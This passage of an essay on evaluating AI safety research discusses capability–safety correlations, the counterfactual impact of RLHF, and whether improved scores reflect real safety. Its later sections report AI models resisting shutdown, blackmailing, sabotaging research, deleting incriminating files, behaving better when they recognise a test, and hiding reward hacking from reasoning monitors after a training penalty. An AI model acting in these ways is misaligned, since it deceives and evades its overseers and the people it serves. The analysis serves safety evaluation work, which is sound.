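*Safetywashing* tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of 2026, so its exact figures are out of date. Later studies mostly support the distinction between what models know and how they behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models knowingly state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

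*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as a measure of *alignment*, and its later use as a standard measure of capability lends some support to their point.

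Models sometimes behave more safely as they become more capable. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents doing long computer tasks, models that followed instructions better also tended to be safer, though the openly available ones still relied on assumptions they hadn't checked. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were generally safer, up to a point. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters often treated malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose, and so gave more usable answers.

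The most careful of the later studies, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), shows how small samples can mislead. It tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agents. Two kinds of safety appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

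They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. In the initial set of 21 models, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Across 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, but the uncertainty is large enough that the relationship may not have changed. Among models from the same company, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero.

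The company that made a model seemed to matter more. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between companies accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. They had only a few models from each company and can't say what caused the differences. Still, the result is encouraging for safety research because it suggests that developers' choices can make equally capable models differ a good deal in safety.

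*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) includes a check on the correlation between capability and safety. Across ten models and ten languages, higher scores on a general knowledge test were associated with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after each model's average and each language's average were subtracted. So a model that was unusually good at Spanish, compared with its other languages, was no harder to attack in Spanish than one would otherwise expect.

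Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle human rights in realistic situations. On this benchmark, waiting for a newer model would have improved safety little or not at all. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised capability by 0.71 points but lowered the average score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 points and safety by only 0.11.

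### Choosing problems that scale does not solve

Ren and colleagues advise working on problems that will persist. They base this advice on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods able to exploit growing amounts of computing eventually overtake those that can't. If scale will fix a problem, a clever fix for today's models will soon be obsolete. adamk and colleagues add that once AI systems automate AI research, safety researchers may have only a small share of the available computing, and should not use it for work that amounts to making models smarter.

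This is sensible advice for a researcher choosing between two problems of similar importance, but it is less useful when timing matters. If larger models will become reliable in 2030 but companies will give models control of important systems in 2028, a method that works by 2028 could prevent a lot of harm.

The advice can also make a successful method look unnecessary. Ren and colleagues think a good safety technique should make a safety property improve with scale, and they credit RLHF with doing this for toxic language, where pretraining and simpler fine-tuning had struggled. Once such a technique is standard, scores on the benchmark for that property will correlate highly with capability. A funder who sees only the correlation might conclude that the problem would have been solved anyway, although developers still have to apply the technique to every new model.

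To separate these possibilities, researchers could train models of several sizes with and without the method, then measure their safety and capability. If the safety gap closes as the models get larger, scale is solving the problem and the method mainly provides the improvement sooner. If the gap stays the same or widens between equally capable models, the method improves safety in a way that scale does not.

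## What would have happened without the research

The *counterfactual impact* of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Comparing models trained with and without a method doesn't measure this, because somebody else might have invented the method a little later. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner.

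Suppose a safeguard prevents 200 serious break-ins a year once developers adopt it. One team finishes it at the start of 2024, and without that team, another would have finished it at the start of 2025. By the end of 2029, the safeguard has prevented 1,200 break-ins, but only the first year's count towards the first team's impact:

$$200 \text{ break-ins a year} \times 1 \text{ year} = 200$$

Usually nobody knows when the second team would have finished. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it would have taken one more year, a 30% chance that it would have taken three, and a 20% chance that nobody would have built the safeguard within ten years. Over those ten years, the first team gains an average of

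$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.4 \text{ years}$$

or 680 break-ins. More than half of that comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would have done it, which is also the hardest of the three probabilities to estimate.

Developing a method early can also bring later research forward, but only if the lack of that method was holding the research up. Debate, for example, needed much larger models as well as RLHF, so having RLHF a year sooner did not necessarily bring useful debate experiments forward by a year.

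People's counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to what they achieved together. One commenter on Christiano's essay gives the example of two people who found a company that neither would have founded alone. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole company, so their impacts add up to twice what they achieved. Conversely, if either of two teams would have developed a method just as soon without the other, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the method exists. Counterfactual impact is therefore useful for deciding what to do next, but it is a poor way to divide credit.

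### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

Christiano published his defence of RLHF about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought that as RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway.

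Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. If he was right, RLHF research, which was meant to make AI safer, left people less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

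His conclusion holds only if RLHF was necessary for ChatGPT's success, nobody else was about to build something similar, and $10 billion was enough to bring powerful AI noticeably closer. Christiano disputed all three claims.

### Whether simpler training would have been enough

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. By his account, it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

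Commenters tried to test this by comparing two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including its models' own highest-rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. One person who used OpenAI's models most days noticed a big improvement between the original GPT-3 and 002, but a much less clear one between 002 and 003. Another, who had gotten unimpressive results from several small Turing tests on 002, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

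These are impressions from a few users, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. 002 had already learned from people's ratings, so it doesn't show what companies would have built if nobody had worked on human feedback. The commenters disagreed about whether 002's training counted as a kind of reinforcement learning.

In a May 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, doubted that a single round of training on human-written answers would have been an adequate alternative. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs, could have come "pretty close", though not easily. He also thought the chat format had made training easier. Raters had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas "complete this text in a helpful way" had confused both them and the model.

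Schulman knew the system better than anyone in the original argument, and his answer mostly supports Christiano. A determined company could probably have made a similar product without reinforcement learning. But it would have needed people to correct the model's outputs repeatedly, which is much closer to RLHF than collecting good examples is.

#### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as a natural experiment. Based on another commenter's analysis of the chatbot's behaviour, he believed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best technique after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

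Others thought Microsoft had done the simpler training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text there to influence it. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time, so the two products differed in more than their training.

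Sydney did expose a gap in Christiano's evidence, which came partly from direct comparisons that showed only modest differences between 002 and 003. Tests on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a few outrageous answers can lose a company a lot of money. RLHF might improve the average answer only slightly and still prevent enough outrageous ones for a cautious company to release the product.

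Microsoft first limited the length of conversations. In March, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive responsible for the chatbot, wrote that a new version used different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Habryka's prediction was at least partly right, but Microsoft changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from RLHF. The episode is decent evidence that a rushed substitute for RLHF was commercially risky, but much weaker evidence about what a careful team could have done with another year.

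### Whether someone else would have built it

Habryka pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good without him.

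Habryka did not consider Schulman an independent case, because he thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Ngo's memory of Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project fits this view. Schulman says he changed his team's direction after GPT-3, which fits Christiano's view. Neither recollection shows what Schulman would have done if nobody at OpenAI had already worked on RLHF.

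There is better evidence that some popular chatbot would have appeared soon. Google had already built two, Meena and LaMDA. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that without ChatGPT, his company would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai was speaking nearly three years later, and he had an obvious reason to suggest that Google hadn't been far behind. He also admitted that Google's chatbot still had many problems in 2022, so a few months may be optimistic.

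OpenAI's own schedule is harder to dismiss. Schulman said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Christiano thought the public would have realised by then, at the latest, how good language models had become. If so, ChatGPT brought that moment forward by at most three and a half months. But Schulman remembers the early fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 as unreliable and occasionally "unhinged", and the model behind Sydney was an early GPT-4. Without any form of RLHF, OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later or made a worse impression with it.

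ChatGPT did make Google hurry. Fortune (2023) reported that the company told its AI teams to prioritise a response, and that some employees called the announcement of its Bard chatbot "rushed" and "botched". This report is compatible with Pichai's remark, since Google was going to release a chatbot anyway and ChatGPT made it do so sooner.

Habryka also complained of an inconsistency. He remembered people defending RLHF research by saying it might not happen without them, but now they said its commercial effects would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF and had wanted to do it early. Later in 2023, on another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the work "mostly a case of acceleration".

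That position is consistent, but it limits the benefits as well as the harms. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without Christiano and his colleagues, they can take credit for two years of its safety benefits but are also responsible for two years of its commercial effects. They can't claim the benefits indefinitely while counting the harms only until a competitor would have caught up.

### From dollars to weeks

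Habryka supported his $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could easily vary by half from one year to another, and that about half of this variation depended on how well AI products did. That leaves between $50 billion and $125 billion for products to explain:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times \$200\text{bn} = \$50\text{bn}, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \$500\text{bn} = \$125\text{bn}$$

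ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of this to be worth $10 billion. Habryka thought that range was about right for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had objected that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the invention of better network designs and many other causes also had a claim on the same investment. If each received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credit would add up to far more than the actual variation. He then noticed that his objection was partly wrong. When causes are independent, it is their variances that add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only

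$$\sqrt{100 \times (\$10\text{bn})^2} = \$100\text{bn}$$

One product could move investment by $10 billion and still explain only 1% of the variance. Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure, which was 2–5% of the total. Another commenter thought the total was too high because the big technology companies couldn't have hired people fast enough to spend that much.

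The two men still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive:

| Estimate by | Cause | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | Releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same rise for a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

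Habryka and Christiano disagree by less than the gap between a few days and 16 weeks suggests, because the first figure is for a single researcher's work and the second is for a whole product. For ChatGPT itself, the middle of Habryka's range is about five times the middle of Christiano's. If half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's estimate for RLHF would be 4–8 weeks, before any reduction for what others would have built anyway.

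Most of the gap comes from how effective the extra money is assumed to be. At $200 billion to $500 billion a year, the industry spends $10 billion in 7 to 18 days. If an extra $10 billion is as effective as the rest and spending stays level, it brings powerful AI forward by one to two and a half weeks. But Habryka guessed that money spent in response to ChatGPT would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. This raises the estimate to between 3 and 13 weeks. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT made the race between companies much worse.

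Growth in spending has the opposite effect. If the industry later spends $1 trillion a year, $10 billion would cover less than four days. Christiano listed several other unknowns, including how quickly extra money stops helping and how much progress depends on skilled people, whose numbers money can't increase right away.

Christiano's figure for his own work came from an even rougher guess, that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. Taking 0.3% of four years gives

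$$0.003 \times 4 \times 365 \approx 4 \text{ days}$$

He called this a wild guess and placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He expected a small number because safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He added that a better argument against his record was that people worried about safety had helped train large language models at all.

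Later events haven't settled how many weeks ChatGPT brought the race forward. Companies have raced since 2023. According to Goldman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" of his own in December 2025 because Google was catching up. But the race would probably look much the same today whether ChatGPT brought it forward by one week or sixteen, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT.

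### Whether arriving earlier does harm

Christiano also questioned whether it was so bad for these capabilities to arrive early. If researchers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt, as companies discovered what their models could do and rushed to invest. For the same reason, he would rather the first world-changing AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If the training run is cheap, companies can suddenly spend ten times as much on the next one.

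ChatGPT's reception is some evidence for this. Language models had been improving for more than two years without much public attention, and then opinion changed within weeks. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, the surprise might have come with GPT-4 or a later model, which would have left governments less time between noticing the technology and having to deal with a dangerous version of it. However, public opinion can change suddenly without a sudden jump in capability, and such a jump would give safety researchers the least time to react.

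On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year in 2023, researchers would later find the easy improvements faster and recover half to two-thirds of the lost time. Powerful AI would then arrive only four to six months later. People would gain 12 months at the beginning and lose six to eight months near the end.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful each period is. On Christiano's figures, the delay helps only if a month near the end is worth less than about one and a half to two times as much as a month at the beginning:

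$$\frac{12}{8} = 1.5, \qquad \frac{12}{6} = 2$$

An extra month is probably worth more later on, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will take the danger more seriously. In 2018, hardly anyone was working to reduce the risk, so an extra month then was worth little. By late 2023, Christiano thought enough preparation was under way to make slowing down immediately worthwhile, even though some of the time gained would be lost later. He made an exception for a pause in which companies kept building chips and data centres, because they could jump ahead as soon as it ended.

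The argument about stored-up progress did not convince even Christiano that faster was better. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though much less harm than speeding up AI in general would. Besides the lost weeks, Habryka worried about a race that included Google and Microsoft. He expected such a race to be harder to regulate, and he considered both companies less careful than the existing AI laboratories. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more.

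Christiano also made an argument that applies to most alignment research. Giving up this research to slow AI down makes no sense if the only reason to slow down is to leave more time for the research. It can make sense only if other people also use the time, for example to write laws or prepare for authoritarian governments that misuse AI. He believed that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. Funders need to compare these two effects, but his comparison was a judgment with no data to support it.

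### Work that companies would do anyway

A problem's *neglectedness* is how little work others would do on it. Working on neglected problems tends to have more counterfactual impact because nobody else is about to solve them. By this standard, much current safety research looks like a poor use of charitable money. A company whose chatbot insults customers or ignores instructions will lose business, so it has good reason to pay for a solution itself. If a foundation pays instead, the company can spend what it saves on making the model more capable.

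If the *Shallow review* is right that more than 500 people at AI companies work on iterative alignment, adding five more would increase that workforce by less than 1%. Five people could make a big difference in a small field such as agent foundations. Companies have little reason to pay for such theory, because it may not help any current product and competitors could use the results for free.

One reply is that companies may act too late. Christiano says that OpenAI's researchers worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that otherwise someone would have done it "later when it mattered". Such a delay is tolerable when the problem is a rude chatbot, but it could be disastrous for a failure that does no commercial damage until an agent has already taken control of a company's computers.

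Companies may also settle for a worse solution. Christiano hoped that early work would steer developers towards a clean, flexible method and away from makeshift fixes that didn't let them change what a model was rewarded for. Commercial pressure helped curb Sydney's threats quickly, which had embarrassed Microsoft in public, but it worked badly on GPT-4o's flattery, which early users seemed to like. Outside funding is therefore most useful for failures that customers don't notice or enjoy.

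Even a company that solves a problem well may keep the solution to itself. An outside team that publishes its work can help every developer, including those with no safety researchers. But careless developers can also use a published method to make their products more attractive, which was much of Habryka's complaint about RLHF. Publishing tests and monitors is easiest to defend, since they are less likely than a new training method to make a model more useful.

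People sometimes neglect a problem for the good reason that they can't see how to solve it, so neglect alone doesn't make a problem worth working on. Christiano's later theoretical research, for example, tried to define mathematically how an estimate should take informal arguments into account. He described the project as "crazy enough that it might not happen" without his team, even if it was a good idea. By late 2023, the team had put in only about three years of full-time work between them. If the project succeeds, its counterfactual impact could be much larger than that of RLHF, which he expected others to develop anyway, but it is also much more likely to produce nothing.

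Funders could replace some of this guesswork with evidence by following up on the proposals they rejected. After two years, they could check how many of those projects went ahead with other money and how often a different team published much the same result. If half of the rejected monitoring projects happened anyway but only a tenth of the theory projects did, a funder would have a reasonable first estimate of how replaceable each kind of work is. The estimate would still be biased, because the rejected proposals were probably weaker than the accepted ones and other funders may have turned them down for the same reasons.

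## When a better score means a safer system

People who estimate counterfactual impact usually assume that a safety method works. The evidence is normally a better score on some test, but scores can improve while a system stays as dangerous as before. Researchers at Anthropic and Google have described several cases in enough detail for outsiders to judge how much of the improvement was real.

### Proxy tasks

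A *proxy task* is one that researchers can measure today and use to track progress towards a goal they can't measure yet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, gives an example. Developers will need to know how aligned future models are, which is hard to find out if the models behave differently when they recognise a test. The proxy task is to try to stop a current model from doing this.

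The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make you believe you had moved closer to the real goal. One of its earlier measures did badly on this test. In 2024, the team worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into recognisable concepts, and judged them partly by how accurately they reproduced the original activations. The error fell, but nobody knew what a smaller error would let the team do, which is one reason it changed course.

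A better proxy task is to train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then ask researchers who don't know the goal to discover it. Success is some evidence that the same methods could uncover a dangerous goal in a later model. But in one such experiment, the investigators had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the job was to search for them. If a model developed a goal by itself, there might be no such documents.

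It therefore helps to ask, as the team does, what the easiest way to succeed would be. Finding a hidden goal by understanding the model would be impressive, but finding it with a good search tool would be much less so.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector for language models that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

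Suppose that 90% of the lies in a benchmark contain an admission, compared with 5% of the lies in real use. A detector that relies on admissions catches 90% of lies in the benchmark and 5% in real use. A second detector that works differently catches 60% in both. A team that chooses by benchmark score will pick the first detector, which catches one-twelfth as many lies in real use as the second.

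The problem grows if developers then penalise the model in training whenever the detector goes off. The penalty falls only on lies that contain an admission, so training may produce a model that lies just as often but never admits it, and the detector would then flag no lies.

### A model that recognised its tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented situations in which the model could do something unethical. In one, it could delete evidence that it had favoured suppliers who paid it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these situations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the new model misbehaved in none, but that more than 80% of the time it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

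To find out whether this recognition was causing the good behaviour, researchers altered the model's activations while it worked. They first gave it two sentences, one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave them a direction, $v$, that roughly represented being in a test. They then subtracted a multiple of $v$ from the activations at every step:

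$$h' = h - \alpha v, \qquad v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{conversation}}$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $h'$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers had to tune $\alpha$ by hand, because a weak change did nothing and a strong one made the model incoherent.

The researchers tried 14 directions, four from pairs of sentences and ten from sparse autoencoders. All of them made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised misbehaviour to 8–9%, while most of the others left it at zero or raised it to 1–5%. The researchers also tried ten random directions, which reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. This control matters because any large disturbance might have damaged the model's good behaviour.

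Google DeepMind's conclusion that Anthropic's tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness" is too strong. The figure of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, and it is still below Sonnet 4's 11%. Two or three points of the 11-point improvement were real if that figure is right, or eight if a direction that gave 3% is a better guide. But both estimates compare an altered Sonnet 4.5 with an unaltered Sonnet 4, which may also have recognised some of the tests.

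Other tests also suggest that the improvement is partly real. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 10% of the time, and it never misbehaved, even when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it mentioned being tested every time, and suppressing that recognition raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi points out that behaviour also improved in situations that the model could not have told apart from ordinary use.

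In the suppression method, the direction that represents being tested might also represent something about ethics. Subtracting it would then make the model behave worse for an unrelated reason. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because its sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. In one altered run, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies this, so it may simply have been thinking less carefully.

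The sample was also small. Even if the model had noticed nothing, zero failures in 100 trials would only rule out a true failure rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a similar set of tests for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. By June 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

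Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that models sometimes act less safely because they conclude that they are being tested on their ability to deceive. Removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenario reduced sabotage, so a bad score can be partly a reaction to how researchers wrote the test.

### A penalty that changed the wording

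Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2%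 to 36.4%.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what this would mean for someone monitoring the model. Suppose that the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and that the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |

Hacking would have risen by a quarter and the number of hidden hacks would have quadrupled, but someone who only counted suspicious words would conclude that hacking had fallen by more than half.

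Google could detect the problem because it measured the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run, where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. But the run was small and not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a major run. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

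### Training on the test

Sonnet 4.5's perfect score may have had another cause besides test recognition. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations similar to those in some of its tests. No other released Claude model had this training.

They studied the effect in Claude Sonnet 4, mainly by measuring its average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of fictional scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its training data could not have included them.

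| Extra training | Amount, in tokens (short pieces of text) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with better ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar scenarios almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, in which another model generates varied situations and checks for problems. Sonnet 4.5 itself had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

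The advice training worked better. In its conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model helps them think it through, so the model never has to decide whether to blackmail anyone. This training produced about the same test score with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the best overall result in the audits. A good score after this training is stronger evidence of a general improvement because the training material is so unlike the test.

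Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. One experiment supports this. In the last step of writing the training conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped, reducing the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

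Some doubt remains, because a model that had merely become better at spotting ethical tests would produce some of the same results, particularly if it also recognised the audits. Suppressing test recognition in the advice-trained model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would help to separate the two explanations. Kutasov and colleagues also used an older version of Anthropic's audit for this comparison.

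Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them all the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could still adopt different values in new situations, so a test made only of cases like those in the fine-tuning might not tell them apart.

### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods, tried them on small models and kept improving their results for up to 48 hours. Each group of five agents worked on one of ten failures, such as sycophancy, deception or giving in to jailbreaks. The experiment could easily have produced better scores without safer models, because an agent with a single number to improve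 is well placed to find flaws in that measure.

Chen and colleagues therefore gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each one, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the original model resists 60% of jailbreaks and the new one resists 90%, the method has closed $0.3/0.4$, or 75%, of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which punishes uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but its geometric mean is only

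$$\sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 20\%$$

A method that closes half of the gap on all three would score 50% and win.

The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate model read their code to look for cheating. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Without this check, an agent could have made a model safe by making it useless. The check was fairly lenient because a method failed only if the whole range of statistical uncertainty around the modified model's score lay below the original model's score.

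For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The improvement persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The selected methods also did better than the original model in almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

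When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the apparent improvement did not carry over. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a safety project, because the same agents produced a more general gain when they optimised several benchmarks.

The top score among many methods also exaggerates that method's quality. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure. If all 150 were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also used the extra benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so Petri is the fairer test of those methods.

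These results cover failures that researchers already know how to measure, in models much weaker than commercial ones. For deception, the original model was Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. The larger model was 4.5 times that size, still far smaller than GPT-3. Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, but there the agents optimised the Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

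### Choosing the checks

Each of the checks in these experiments can expose a different kind of false improvement, and each can fail:

| Check | What it can expose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An audit that nobody trained on | A method that only fits one test | The model recognises the audit |
| A new setting | Good behaviour that depends on familiar details | The new setting is too similar to the old one |
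| A larger model | A fix that works only on weak models | Much more capable models behave differently |
| A simple baseline | A complicated method that adds nothing | Both methods share the same flaw |

A change of setting as small as a different name can affect a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in the research scenario when the AI in it was not called Claude. They also traced the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been good enough for chatbots but did not prepare the models to act as agents with tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the model did not need them.

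Simple baselines matter because researchers like sophisticated methods. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning instead of analysing its activations, and the reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. If they had started with an elaborate method, they might have credited it with solving a problem that only required clearer instructions.

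The same case also shows the value of a new setting. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Confusion was a good explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but it did not fully explain this kind of behaviour in other models.

An audit becomes less useful each time researchers use its results to improve a method. A funder could therefore ask applicants to name a test before the project starts and run it only at the end. It would be even better if another group designed the test and kept the details secret.

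### False assurance

False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not justify. It is harmful because people take fewer precautions with a system they believe is safe. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test carries this risk, because it can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

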